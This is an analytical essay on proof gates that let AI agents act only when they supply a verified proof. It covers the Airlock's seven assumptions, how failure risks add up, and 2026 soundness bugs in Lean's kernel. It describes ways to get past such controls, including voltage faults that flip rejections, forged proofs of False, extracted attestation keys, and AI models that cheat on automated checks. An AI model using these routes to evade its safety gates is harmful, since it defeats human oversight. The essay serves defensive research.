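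Smith's example of the moon, Hatfield-Dodds's example of human biology and Young's inequality are all about the outside world. Fetzer's argument is about the device, and Dickson's limitation covers both. Barwise thought the outside world was much harder to model, especially when it includes people, and wrote that modelling a computer was "a piece of cake" by comparison.

An incomplete model of the outside world weakens other safeguards as well as proof gates. A human screener who follows the same hazard list would also approve a pathogen missing from it. The distinctive claim for a proof gate is that no intelligence, however great, can make it act without a valid proof. That claim can be true even if the hazard list is poor, but it is false if an attacker can make the device accept an invalid proof. Whether to believe it therefore depends on how far the model of the device can be trusted.

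### Derived from physics or fitted to measurements

A proof about a chip needs premises about its transistors. In the 2024 exchange, participants disagreed about where such premises come from. Omohundro held that engineering models are grounded in completely known laws of physics. One participant defended the physics by explaining that physicists know how quantum field theory, the basic theory of particles, simplifies to the quantum mechanics of atoms, and how that simplifies to the physics of fluids, solids and electromagnetism. Each step loses accuracy, but physicists know what they are leaving out and can do a more exact calculation if they need one. For example, they ignore the gravity between water molecules when calculating water's freezing point, because it is far too weak to matter.

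A critic replied that engineers seldom work this way. They use different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. They take many numbers from experiments and then overbuild, so that whatever the model leaves out has little effect. Models fitted to measurements are often more accurate than models built from basic physics. The critic doubted that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could predict the unusual kinds of ice that form under high pressure.

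The defender had worked on molecular simulations and gave an example from semiconductors. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can help carry a current. For decades, the only practical method of calculating it from basic physics gave values that were too small. Researchers knew this and didn't adjust their results to match experiments, which suggests that they report such calculations honestly.

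But the example is awkward for anyone who wants to prove things about chips. The band gap affects how much current leaks through a switched-off transistor, so a proof that started from the calculated value would have had a false premise. The defender was inclined to agree with the critic about formal verification, and argued only that the basic laws would give the right answer to someone with unlimited computing power.

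Both may be right, but the critic's point matters more for a proof gate. If engineers could derive a transistor's behaviour from basic physics, with a limit on the error at every step, they could calculate how it behaves under untested conditions. A model fitted to measurements is reliable only under conditions similar to those measured.

Suppose a manufacturer has tested its transistors between 0.9 and 1.1 volts and between 0 and 85 °C. Any proof that the checker's output stays at 0 after a rejection assumes that the voltage and temperature are within these ranges, even if nobody has written this down. If an attacker lowers the supply to 0.6 volts, the proof no longer applies, and the chip might still work, shut down safely or open the valves.

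### Lack of certainty and size of risk

Fetzer's argument would apply in full to a chip that departed from its model once in a billion years, even under attack, because people would still know its reliability only from experience. Dickson's limitation would also hold, as would Smith's complaint that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. These arguments count against the claim that hardware could make an action as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, but they give a regulator no reason to reject the chip.

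The false alarm at Thule is a different kind of evidence, because a real system failed when a model left out something important. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, generalises from such cases. She had signed the angry letter of 1989, but she later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. Smith had said something close to this. Leveson also wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If so, incomplete models of the outside world are a large risk.

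The critics offer much less evidence about the device. Leveson's remark even suggests that hardware causes few accidents, and McCarthy thought programmers would be much better off if machine failure were their usual problem. However, nobody is trying to cause an accident, so a low accident rate is little evidence of how a chip would withstand an intelligent attacker. To show that the risk to a proof gate is large, critics would need cases in which people deliberately made real chips violate their models and gained something useful by it. Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, is one such case.

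## The case for a guarantee with its assumptions listed

Some researchers accept the critics' main point, that a proof covers only a model, but still want the proof. They read the guarantee as a conditional theorem: if certain assumptions are true, the gate never acts without a valid proof. The theorem is only as useful as its assumptions are credible, so they try to keep the assumptions few, list them all and defend each one separately.

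seL4 is a verified operating system kernel whose unproved parts still need tests. *What the Proofs Assume* lists everything the proof takes for granted, including about 340 lines of assembly code for Arm processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as modelled. The seL4 team writes that "Assumptions are not limitations or problems", since people who want to trust the kernel can examine a few specific things instead of many thousands of lines.

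The seL4 team reports no functional defects in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code since completing the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in start-up code and in its assumptions about compilers and hardware. So the failures in verified versions of the kernel came from the proof's assumptions. This record comes from testing and ordinary use, so it is better evidence about the code than about hardware under attack.

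*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to AI systems that act in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors, so the two camps overlap. A system qualifies if it has a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If neither is possible, it may be an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing.

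*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It adds that nobody can yet give strong assurances of this kind about how the most advanced AI systems behave. A proof gate doesn't need those assurances, because it checks the AI's requests rather than the AI itself.

### Why the Airlock's state stays within the contract

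Ciliberto and colleagues give the most detailed version of the conditional theorem. Their guarantee covers the Airlock, a software gate that carries out an AI agent's request only if it comes with a proof, and rests on seven assumptions.

The proofs concern a state, which describes whatever the contract covers, such as the money committed so far, as the Airlock's tools would report it. Each tool has a model, a description of all the states that using the tool might lead to. Four assumptions concern the state:

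- Sound checking (A1): if the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true in the chosen logic.
- Coverage (A2): a tool's model includes every state that using the tool can really lead to, even halfway through.
- Initialisation and control (A3): the contract starts in a permitted state, and a control routine that the Airlock runs between the agent's calls keeps it in one.
- Execution integrity (A4): the Airlock runs its algorithm as written. In particular, it carries out exactly the call that the proof was about, and only once.

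The control routine is necessary because the world changes while the agent is thinking. Suppose an agent may spend 100 euros on rented computers. The bill stands at 90 euros, the running jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 3 minutes. The control routine can wait another p minutes only if

90 + 2(p + 3) ≤ 100,

so it has to act within 2 minutes. It is a theorem that this rule keeps the bill within the budget as long as the figures are right. Whether the jobs really stop within 3 minutes is a matter of coverage.

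Under these four assumptions, the state is permitted at every moment from the start of the contract to its close (Theorem 1). The proof takes the operations one at a time. The contract starts in a permitted state (A3). If the control routine runs next, every state in its model is permitted (A3), and the real outcome is among them (A2). If one of the agent's calls runs next, the checker must have accepted a proof for it (A4). The proved statement is therefore true (A1), so every state in the tool's model is permitted, and the real outcome is again among them (A2). The same reasoning applies to every later operation.

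### From the state to the world

Things can go wrong outside the Airlock even when the state is permitted. The travel agency's agent, for example, may commit at most 2,000 euros of a family's money. The Airlock records each payment's maximum amount in a ledger before asking the payment provider to approve it. Three hotel nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros bring the ledger to 1,900. If the provider then lets one hotel add 150 euros in fees beyond its approved limit, the family pays 2,050 euros, even though the ledger total is still 1,900 and Theorem 1 still holds.

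Two further assumptions close this gap. Fidelity (A5) means that the state remains a true description of the world. For each payment, let a be the amount charged, u the limit that the provider approved and r the amount in the ledger. Fidelity then requires

a ≤ u ≤ r,

and the extra fees violate a ≤ u. Adequacy (A6) means that whenever a permitted state truly describes the world, the world is safe. Here it follows by adding up the payments: the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which is at most 2,000 euros. Theorem 3 states that, under A1 to A6, the world itself stays safe from the start of the contract to its close.

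Each of the critics' objections concerns a different assumption. Fidelity fails if the synthesiser's chemistry produces a different strand from the one on file. Adequacy fails if the hazard list lacks a pathogen, at least when "safe" means that nobody makes a dangerous virus. Execution integrity fails if a voltage dip turns a rejection into an acceptance.

The last assumption, isolation (A7), is that the agent can affect the world only through the Airlock. An agent that had copied the family's card number could pay a hotel directly, and the ledger wouldn't show it. Ciliberto and colleagues prefer to shut the agent in a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's memory or credentials and no network connection, except perhaps to the company that runs the agent's AI model. An engineer can then analyse the tools once, and the result applies to every agent, however hostile or intelligent. They also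 consider widening the models to include everything a hostile agent might do, but if that includes overspending during any call, no call can have a valid proof, and the Airlock has to reject them all.

Remote attestation, which isn't one of the seven assumptions, gives the parties evidence that some of them hold on a machine they can't see. This allows even a stranger to host the Airlock. If an attacker has extracted the attestation key, as researchers have done with commercial processors, the theorems are still true, but the machine may not be running the program they apply to.

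### What each assumption depends on

On a real machine, the seven assumptions have mathematical, computational and physical parts. People can prove the mathematical parts, but the computational parts depend on hardness assumptions, and the physical parts depend on how devices and their surroundings behave.

| Assumption | Mathematical | Computational | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checking (A1) | The logic is sound and the checker follows its rules | None | None, if A4 covers the chip |
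| Coverage (A2) | The tool's code leads only to states in the model | Nobody can forge replies from outside services | Devices and services stay within the model |
| Initialisation and control (A3) | Every state in the control routine's model is permitted | None | None |
| Execution integrity (A4) | The machine code matches the algorithm | Nobody can forge the signature on the rules | The processor and memory do what the code specifies |
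| Fidelity (A5) | The state stays true if devices and services behave as described | Nobody can forge the messages it relies on | Valves, sensors and services behave as described |
| Adequacy (A6) | A permitted and true state implies safety as defined | None | None, but people must define safety well |
| Isolation (A7) | The sandbox's code leaves no other route | The agent can't forge credentials | Memory protection holds and nobody reaches the wiring |

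Three of the seven assumptions, sound checking, control and adequacy, can be proved entirely by mathematics. The other four always depend partly on physical facts. For the synthesiser, execution integrity seems the most vulnerable, because a single wrong bit at a critical moment would open the valves even if the other six assumptions held.

### Adding up the chances of failure

How sure can someone be of a conclusion if the argument is valid but the premises are only probable? Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, starts from this question, and in 1975 Adams and Levine had studied how much uncertainty can pass from premises to conclusion. For the Airlock the answer is short. A violation can occur only if at least one assumption fails, so

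P(violation) ≤ P(A1 fails) + P(A2 fails) + … + P(A7 fails).

The failures don't have to be independent. If one power surge breaks both execution integrity and isolation, the sum counts the surge twice and so overstates the risk.

In this example, a synthesiser runs behind an Airlock for a year. The table gives an invented chance, out of 10,000, that each assumption fails during that year.

| A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | A7 | Sum |
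|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 35 | 100 |

The chance of a violation is then at most 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The true figure may be lower, since some failures are harmless, such as a fault that turns an acceptance into a rejection. Engineers can also use the sum to decide what to work on first. A perfect proof checker would reduce the limit only to 0.99%, whereas halving the risk that isolation fails would reduce it to about 0.83%.

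In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the same sum to a small part of an argument that an AI system can't help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. They thought such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially about future events. A regulator would presumably want much better than 95% for a machine that could make a virus. Getting the limit on the total chance of failure down to one in a million would require each of seven assumptions to have only about a one-in-seven-million chance of failing.

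### Repeated attempts and the weakest assumption

The invented numbers cover a whole year. Estimates per attempt can look much more reassuring than they are. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system with a proof stays safe for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

Suppose an attacker disturbs the synthesiser's power supply once a second, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the valves. The chance of success is about 8% after a day and over 92% after 30 days. These figures assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but an attacker who learns from failures would do better. The synthesiser could lock itself after ten rejections, if the attacker can't also disturb the rejection counter.

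Some assumptions are no more likely to be false after many attacks than after one. A proof checker either has a bug that lets a false statement through or it doesn't. If the chance that it has one is 1 in 10,000, a million attempts don't change that. They only make the attacker more likely to find the bug, and the bound already counts any such bug as a failure. A superintelligence can't increase this term of the sum, and to that extent Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a proof holds against any intelligence.

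The term for execution integrity is different because it depends on the attacker. The figure of 10 in 10,000 may have come from machines that nobody was attacking. If an attacker who holds the device can cause the right fault half the time, that term becomes 5,000 in 10,000, and the upper limit on the chance of a violation rises from 1% to 50.9%. Even if the other six assumptions were certain to hold, the limit would still be 50%. An attacker can also read the list of assumptions and will target the weakest one.

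Duplication helps only if it strengthens the weakest part. Requiring two separately written proof checkers to accept would make a fatal bug much less likely. But if both run on the same chip, one fault in the circuit that combines their answers could still open the valves.

### Numbers for an attacker nobody has met

Nobody knows how often a superintelligence would succeed in breaking a chip, so it is unclear where the number for execution integrity would come from. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety argument to confidence in a weather forecast. If it has rained on 1 in 20 of the days that a forecaster said would be sunny, people can be 95% confident in the next forecast of sun, as long as the past is a guide to the future. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s failed within a decade, and the failure rate has since fallen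 to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers know these rates from the record of many bridges, but there is no comparable record for superintelligent attackers.

Barrett and colleagues admit that numerical risk estimates are hard to justify even for current AI systems. They tried simulating a panel of experts with language models, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. The objection seems right about the figures, since anyone who quotes a 1% risk from a superintelligence is mostly guessing.

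Dalrymple and colleagues reply to a related objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The same argument applies to beliefs about an unknown attacker. A superintelligence might also deceive a human screener, and nobody knows the probability of that either. This is a good reason not to prefer the screener merely because nobody has listed the screener's assumptions, but it doesn't show that the synthesiser is safe enough to build.

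A stronger reply is that the list is useful without any numbers. However intelligent the attacker, a violation requires at least one of the seven assumptions to fail, so defenders know what to test and protect. Engineers organise this work in an assurance case, also called a safety case, a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each part. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, calls for an argument as close as possible to a valid proof and a record of every doubt that could defeat it. Barrett and colleagues used this method and found that trying to estimate confidence improved the argument, even though the estimates were unreliable.

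Some engineers count doubts instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that they might report resolving 17 of 20 doubts without meaning that the system is 85% likely to be safe. Such a count can mislead because the doubts differ so much in scope. Whether the Airlock runs its algorithm as written counts as one doubt, but it covers every transistor in the processor.

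Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record whether they have proved each condition, made someone responsible for it, reduced the risk through testing or monitoring, or accepted the risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is stricter about acceptance. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. They held that a doubt may remain only after someone has assessed the risk, communicated it and had it accepted. They also thought confidence estimates are most useful once the argument is sound and its authors have dealt with the doubts.

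For a family's holiday, it is clear who can accept the risk, and a deposit or insurance could cover the loss. The people a synthesised virus would infect haven't signed any contract, and compensation wouldn't undo an epidemic. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that a contract can harm outsiders and suggest requiring extra approval for some contracts.

### Six points of disagreement

Nobody in this debate disputes that the conclusion follows if the assumptions hold. The three positions part on how well the assumptions would survive an attacker far more intelligent than the gate's builders, and on six points in particular:

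1. Whether proof checkers are sound in practice. Tegmark and Omohundro trust a program short enough to read in full, while Ciliberto and colleagues treat soundness as an assumption and suggest using several checkers. Fetzer allowed proofs about the checking algorithm but not about the program running on a chip.
2. Whether cryptography resists any intelligence. Omohundro would add hardness assumptions to the axioms. On the conditional view they are further terms in the sum, and a new algorithm could make them false everywhere at once.
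3. Whether a proof can reach the fabricated chip. Omohundro hopes to derive a chip's behaviour from known physics, whereas his critics expect engineers to keep relying on models fitted to measurements. The seL4 team thinks that some physical assumptions will always remain and that people must check them by other means.
4. Whether an attacker can make a correct checker give a wrong answer. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that hold under specified physical attacks. Critics doubt that anyone can specify the attacks that matter, and defenders of the conditional guarantee need to know how often such attacks succeed.
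5. Whether a device can keep a key secret from the person who holds it. Tegmark and Omohundro count on tamper sensors, while Ciliberto and colleagues rely on remote attestation, which depends on the key staying hidden.
6. What greater intelligence adds to a physical attack. If a superintelligence needs much the same equipment, access and number of attempts as the best human laboratories, then those laboratories can measure how strong a gate is. If it can find physical weaknesses that they would never think of, their measurements give only a lower limit on the risk.

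## Whether the proof checker is sound in practice

If the hazard list is complete and nobody can forge the regulator's signature, a customer who can only submit proofs needs one that the checker accepts by mistake to get a virus from the DNA synthesiser. The most useful would be a proof of False, a statement that is never true. In standard logics every statement follows from False, so anyone with such a proof could add a line or two and get any order accepted.

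Even on a chip that never errs, ruling this out requires a consistent logic, meaning one whose rules cannot prove False, and a program that applies those rules correctly. These two requirements are supposed to be the purely mathematical part of the guarantee.

### Why consistency is relative

Logics sometimes fail. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of his day by asking whether the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes two repairs from the same decade. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms that don't allow such sets, and Russell sorted objects into types so that nobody can write the paradox down. Most mathematicians now work in ZFC, a descendant of Zermelo's system, while Lean, their favourite language for computer-checked proofs, uses type theory.

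Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how much a consistency proof for Lean's logic can reassure us. Under this theorem, a consistent logic can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. An inconsistent logic can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be a bad sign. Any worthwhile proof of consistency has to assume something that the logic itself can't prove, and then someone can ask whether that assumption is consistent.

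Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC is consistent with the added axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on this work by proving that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in ZFC with that axiom. Such statements can describe programs and digital circuits.

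Consistency is weaker than soundness, because a consistent logic can still prove something false, such as that a certain program eventually stops when it actually runs forever. But consistency is often enough for a gate. Suppose a consistent logic proved that no order of some kind contains a listed sequence, and this was false. Then some particular order would contain one, and the logic could prove that by a letter-by-letter check. It would then prove both a statement and its negation, which a consistent logic can't do. The same argument covers any claim whose failure would show up in a finite calculation, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory.

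Mathematicians have found no contradiction in Zermelo's approach in more than a century of work. A regulator who distrusts very large infinities can also choose a weaker logic, since rules about strings of letters hardly need such infinities. A superintelligence might still find a contradiction, but this seems the least likely way for a gate to fail.

### Eight bugs in a month

The programs have a worse record. Joachim Breitner works on Lean at the Lean FRO, which develops it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few soundness bugs for many years. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them.

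In March, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in the kernels of proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs. The search found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq) and none in Lean's official kernel, though one turned up there four months later. A search like this can show that a kernel is unsound but not that it is sound, because a better searcher may find what this one missed.

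On 22 July the Lean team fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file may contain programs that run while Lean reads it, and only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The Lean team recommends checking untrusted proofs with a tool called comparator, which passes only the finished proof, as plain data, to a separate kernel. The bug didn't affect people who did so.

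The next bug let Lean accept a proof of False. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug behind it. The Lean team posted a fix within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, recounts this in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When the kernel processed a certain complicated kind of data type, it dropped part of the definition before checking it. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

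The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In August, VulnCheck listed the bug in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026).

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) list the fixes. The table leaves out the fixes that concern only robustness.

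| Fixed in 2026 | Reported by | What was wrong | How far a false proof got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hulin | A missing check on one kind of definition | Worked only from inside the kernel's own process |
| 28 July | Gopinathan, from Kumar's proof | A missing check on complicated data types | Passed comparator and an old version of nanoda |
| 10 August | Selsam | Three mistakes in handling definitions and modules | One could pass comparator; nanoda caught all three |
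| 21 August | Selsam | Earlier comparisons could change later answers | nanoda rejected both exploits |
| 21 August | Selsam | A test gave a wrong answer on malformed input | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August | Selsam | A counter in memory could overflow | Worked only on kernels that use Lean's runtime |

That makes eight soundness bugs found in a month in a kernel that thousands of people relied on. Nobody used them to do harm, and most of the people who found them were looking for them. Yet a few weeks of searching with strong AI exposed bugs that years of ordinary use had not. So greater intelligence helps an attacker against a checker that nobody has proved correct, even when the attacker can only send it proofs.

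The Lean team could publish a fix for everyone at once, but a bug in a checker etched into a synthesiser's chip would be permanent. If the checker can receive updates, whoever controls them can also bypass the check.

### What a second checker adds

In March de Moura had defended a different safeguard, which is that Lean stores each finished proof as data, so anyone can recheck it with an independently written program. A false proof then goes undetected only if every checker people use accepts it, but in July two checkers accepted the same false proof.

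Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a sign that independent checkers add little. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing large proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Paulson helped create Isabelle, which doesn't need to store proofs.

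His observation was out of date almost immediately. On 1 August de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found by then, and later that month it rejected both exploits of the faulty comparisons. De Moura also replied that the false Collatz proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The nanoda bug had been reported and fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so a user with the latest nanoda would have been safe. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report.

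Still, the case shows what an attacker has to do. The checkers don't need to share a bug, because a single proof can use a different one in each. Suppose that the attacker can find a usable bug in any one checker with probability p. If the bugs are independent, the chance of finding one in each of k checkers is

p^k.

If p is 1 in 100, a second checker lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The second figure is an upper limit, because the attacker must also exploit all the bugs with a single proof, and some bugs can't be combined.

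Bugs in checkers for the same logic are rarely independent, though. Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the Collatz bug as well, because its treatment of data types is a port of the official code. The bug that let the same false proof through both Lean and nanoda in August suggests that two programmers can also make one mistake separately. If c is the chance of a usable bug that all the checkers share, the risk becomes

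c + (1 − c)p^k.

If the chance c that all the checkers fail together is 1 in 1,000, two checkers leave a total risk of about 11 in 10,000. Ten checkers still leave 10 in 10,000, so after the second one it makes more sense to reduce c than to add more checkers.

A better attacker also raises p. An attacker who finds every bug will succeed whenever each checker has one, and after the summer of 2026 it would be optimistic to put p for an unverified checker far below 1. If p is 0.9, two checkers leave an 81% risk. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of Lean checkers, had 36 entries in December 2026. Even if their bugs were independent, the same p would give a 2% chance that all 36 had a usable bug, although a proof that exploited all of them might be impossible to write. Using different checkers together therefore works well only when each is already hard to break.

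### Mistakes around the checker

A checker depends on other software. The overflowing counter in the table was in Lean's runtime, the support code under every compiled Lean program. A hostile proof could make the counter wrap around and corrupt memory, at least on a machine with 18 gigabytes free. In April, kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* described a similar problem. AI agents had written a file-compression program in Lean and proved it correct, but the runtime's memory handling had a bug that was not in the verified code. Lean's kernel also used an outdated library for arithmetic on large numbers. Some versions contained errors that could make the kernel accept false results.

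Other mistakes come from trusting code outside the kernel. Lean can evaluate an expression slowly, by following definitions, or quickly, by running compiled code. For one text-handling function, the two methods gave different answers on an extreme input. The security company Trail of Bits used this contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the kernel wasn't at fault. The proof used an option that requires trusting the compiler as well, and Lean listed this extra assumption among the proof's axioms. A gate can block such proofs by rejecting any that use an axiom outside a fixed list.

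A sound checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would show up when nobody could prove the statement, but a statement that is wrong because it is too easy to prove gives no such warning. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

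The synthesiser avoids the crudest form of this problem because it forms the statement itself. But someone still has to check the definitions the statement uses. In Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, those definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena considers the completed proof the best evidence that they are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A regulator can't reason this way, because a hazard definition that misses half the hazards makes proofs easier.

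### A bet on undetected false proofs

In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on how long a false proof could survive expert scrutiny, with the loser to pay a charity of the winner's choice. One of them predicts that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and that at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss in public, yet whose flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

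The person betting in favour has worked in cybersecurity and formal methods. He expects companies to train their models heavily on Lean, because it checks answers automatically, and such training regularly produces models that cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the kernel bugs because someone asked them to or while they were trying to pass a test. He also learned from working in security never to assume that the last vulnerability has been fixed.

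His opponent writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. He agrees that more soundness bugs will appear and that some AI will exploit them, but he thinks the Lean community would notice in time. A false proof breaks easily. For example, if someone wrote the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean source, Lean would report an error before the definition reached the kernel. Investigators can also load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean, where it can't run any code, and examine it in many ways. A text search tends to reveal the code that a cheat needs. He worries most about volume, because models can now write 100 million lines, and a small trick is hard to find in so many.

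Breitner's experience gives the second man some support. As of 3 December, he had seen no AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had.

For a proof gate, however, 48 hours is too long. The synthesiser acts as soon as its checker accepts a proof, without anyone discussing it first. A proof that an order contains no listed sequence also looks like thousands of others, so it wouldn't make experts suspicious the way a refutation of a famous conjecture does. Even if someone found the flaw within an hour, the customer would already have the DNA. Gates need a checker that is right the first time, so the outcome of the bet will be better evidence about mathematics than about gates.

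### Checkers with their own proofs

The obvious remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 15 October 2026) announced that Lean came with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean checker written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. False does not hold in any model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

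The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, as one would expect from Gödel's theorem. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, which caused most of the bugs of July and August, and it doesn't slow the checker down. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

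Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. This looks circular, because a bug in that kernel could have let a false proof through. That is very unlikely to happen by accident, but a hostile AI could try to make it happen, and an AI did write this proof. Rechecking the proof with several other kernels would make such an attack much harder.

The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or Lean's runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI translate the checker into Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron depends on a different compiler and runtime, so requiring both checkers to accept a proof leaves only faults that affect both. Multiplying their failure probabilities works well here, because the main source of shared mistakes, the checking algorithm, is covered by the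 proof. Lean's most cautious mode runs these two along with the other kernels, and adds a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. Stopping is also the right response for a gate, because it keeps the valves shut.

In Lean4lean, a more ambitious project, Carneiro is formalizing Lean's type theory and proving that a checker modelled closely on the official C++ kernel implements it. In August the consistency proof did not yet cover the data types behind the Collatz bug, so the checker could contain the bug even though it was partly verified. De Moura thinks finishing that part of the proof would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the work to be complete within a few months.

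### Why a small logic is easier

Lean's logic is hard to verify because so much is built into it, including data types and a test for whether two expressions are equal once worked out, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. The test never wrongly declared two expressions equal, but it sometimes missed an equality. It could confirm that A equals B and B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel also stored earlier results and combined them, so the result of a test could depend on what the kernel had checked before. Two of the August exploits grew out of that. On 3 December theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, reported that the latest test version of Lean seemed to have an equality test without this gap.

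Paulson would keep recursive functions and data types out of the kernel. In set theory or simple type theory, a few axioms are enough to construct them, just as mathematicians construct fractions from whole numbers. The constructions are laborious, but a mistake in one can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step against the original axioms. He recommends HOL Light and HOL4, which have very small kernels, to users who care most about soundness, and admits that Isabelle has had more bugs than either.

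Metamath, the system with the 300-line checker, goes further. A Metamath statement is a string of symbols, and practically the only step is substitution. The checker takes an earlier statement, replaces its variables with expressions, and compares the result symbol by symbol with what the proof requires. It also checks that certain variables stay distinct. It has no built-in data types and does no calculation, so there is no other equality test to get wrong, and a full description of correct behaviour fits on a few pages. Even the axioms of logic are part of the input, so a gate would have to take them from the signed rules file. Otherwise, a customer could add False as an axiom.

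The drawback is that Metamath proofs are long, because they spell out every calculation that Lean's kernel would do by itself. This is a nuisance for a mathematician, but a synthesiser could accept it, since an AI would write the proof and checking time grows only in proportion to length. Tegmark and Omohundro's trust in short checkers is therefore more reasonable than what happened to Lean over the summer would suggest, as long as the gate uses a short one. It would be better still to have a proof that those 300 lines are correct, and that the far longer Python system that runs them is too.

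Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, comes closest to a complete proof of soundness. Kumar, who published the Collatz disproof, is one of its authors. Its main theorem states that every theorem exported by the machine code running on the processor is valid in higher-order logic, the small logic of HOL Light. The proof first shows that HOL Light's rules are sound, given a suitable set theory. It then shows that Candle's kernel creates theorems only by those rules, and that the programming language prevents any other code from forging one. Finally, a verified compiler translates the program into machine code without changing what it does. HOL4 checked the whole argument. A compiler bug like those that worry Con-leche's developers would contradict the theorem.

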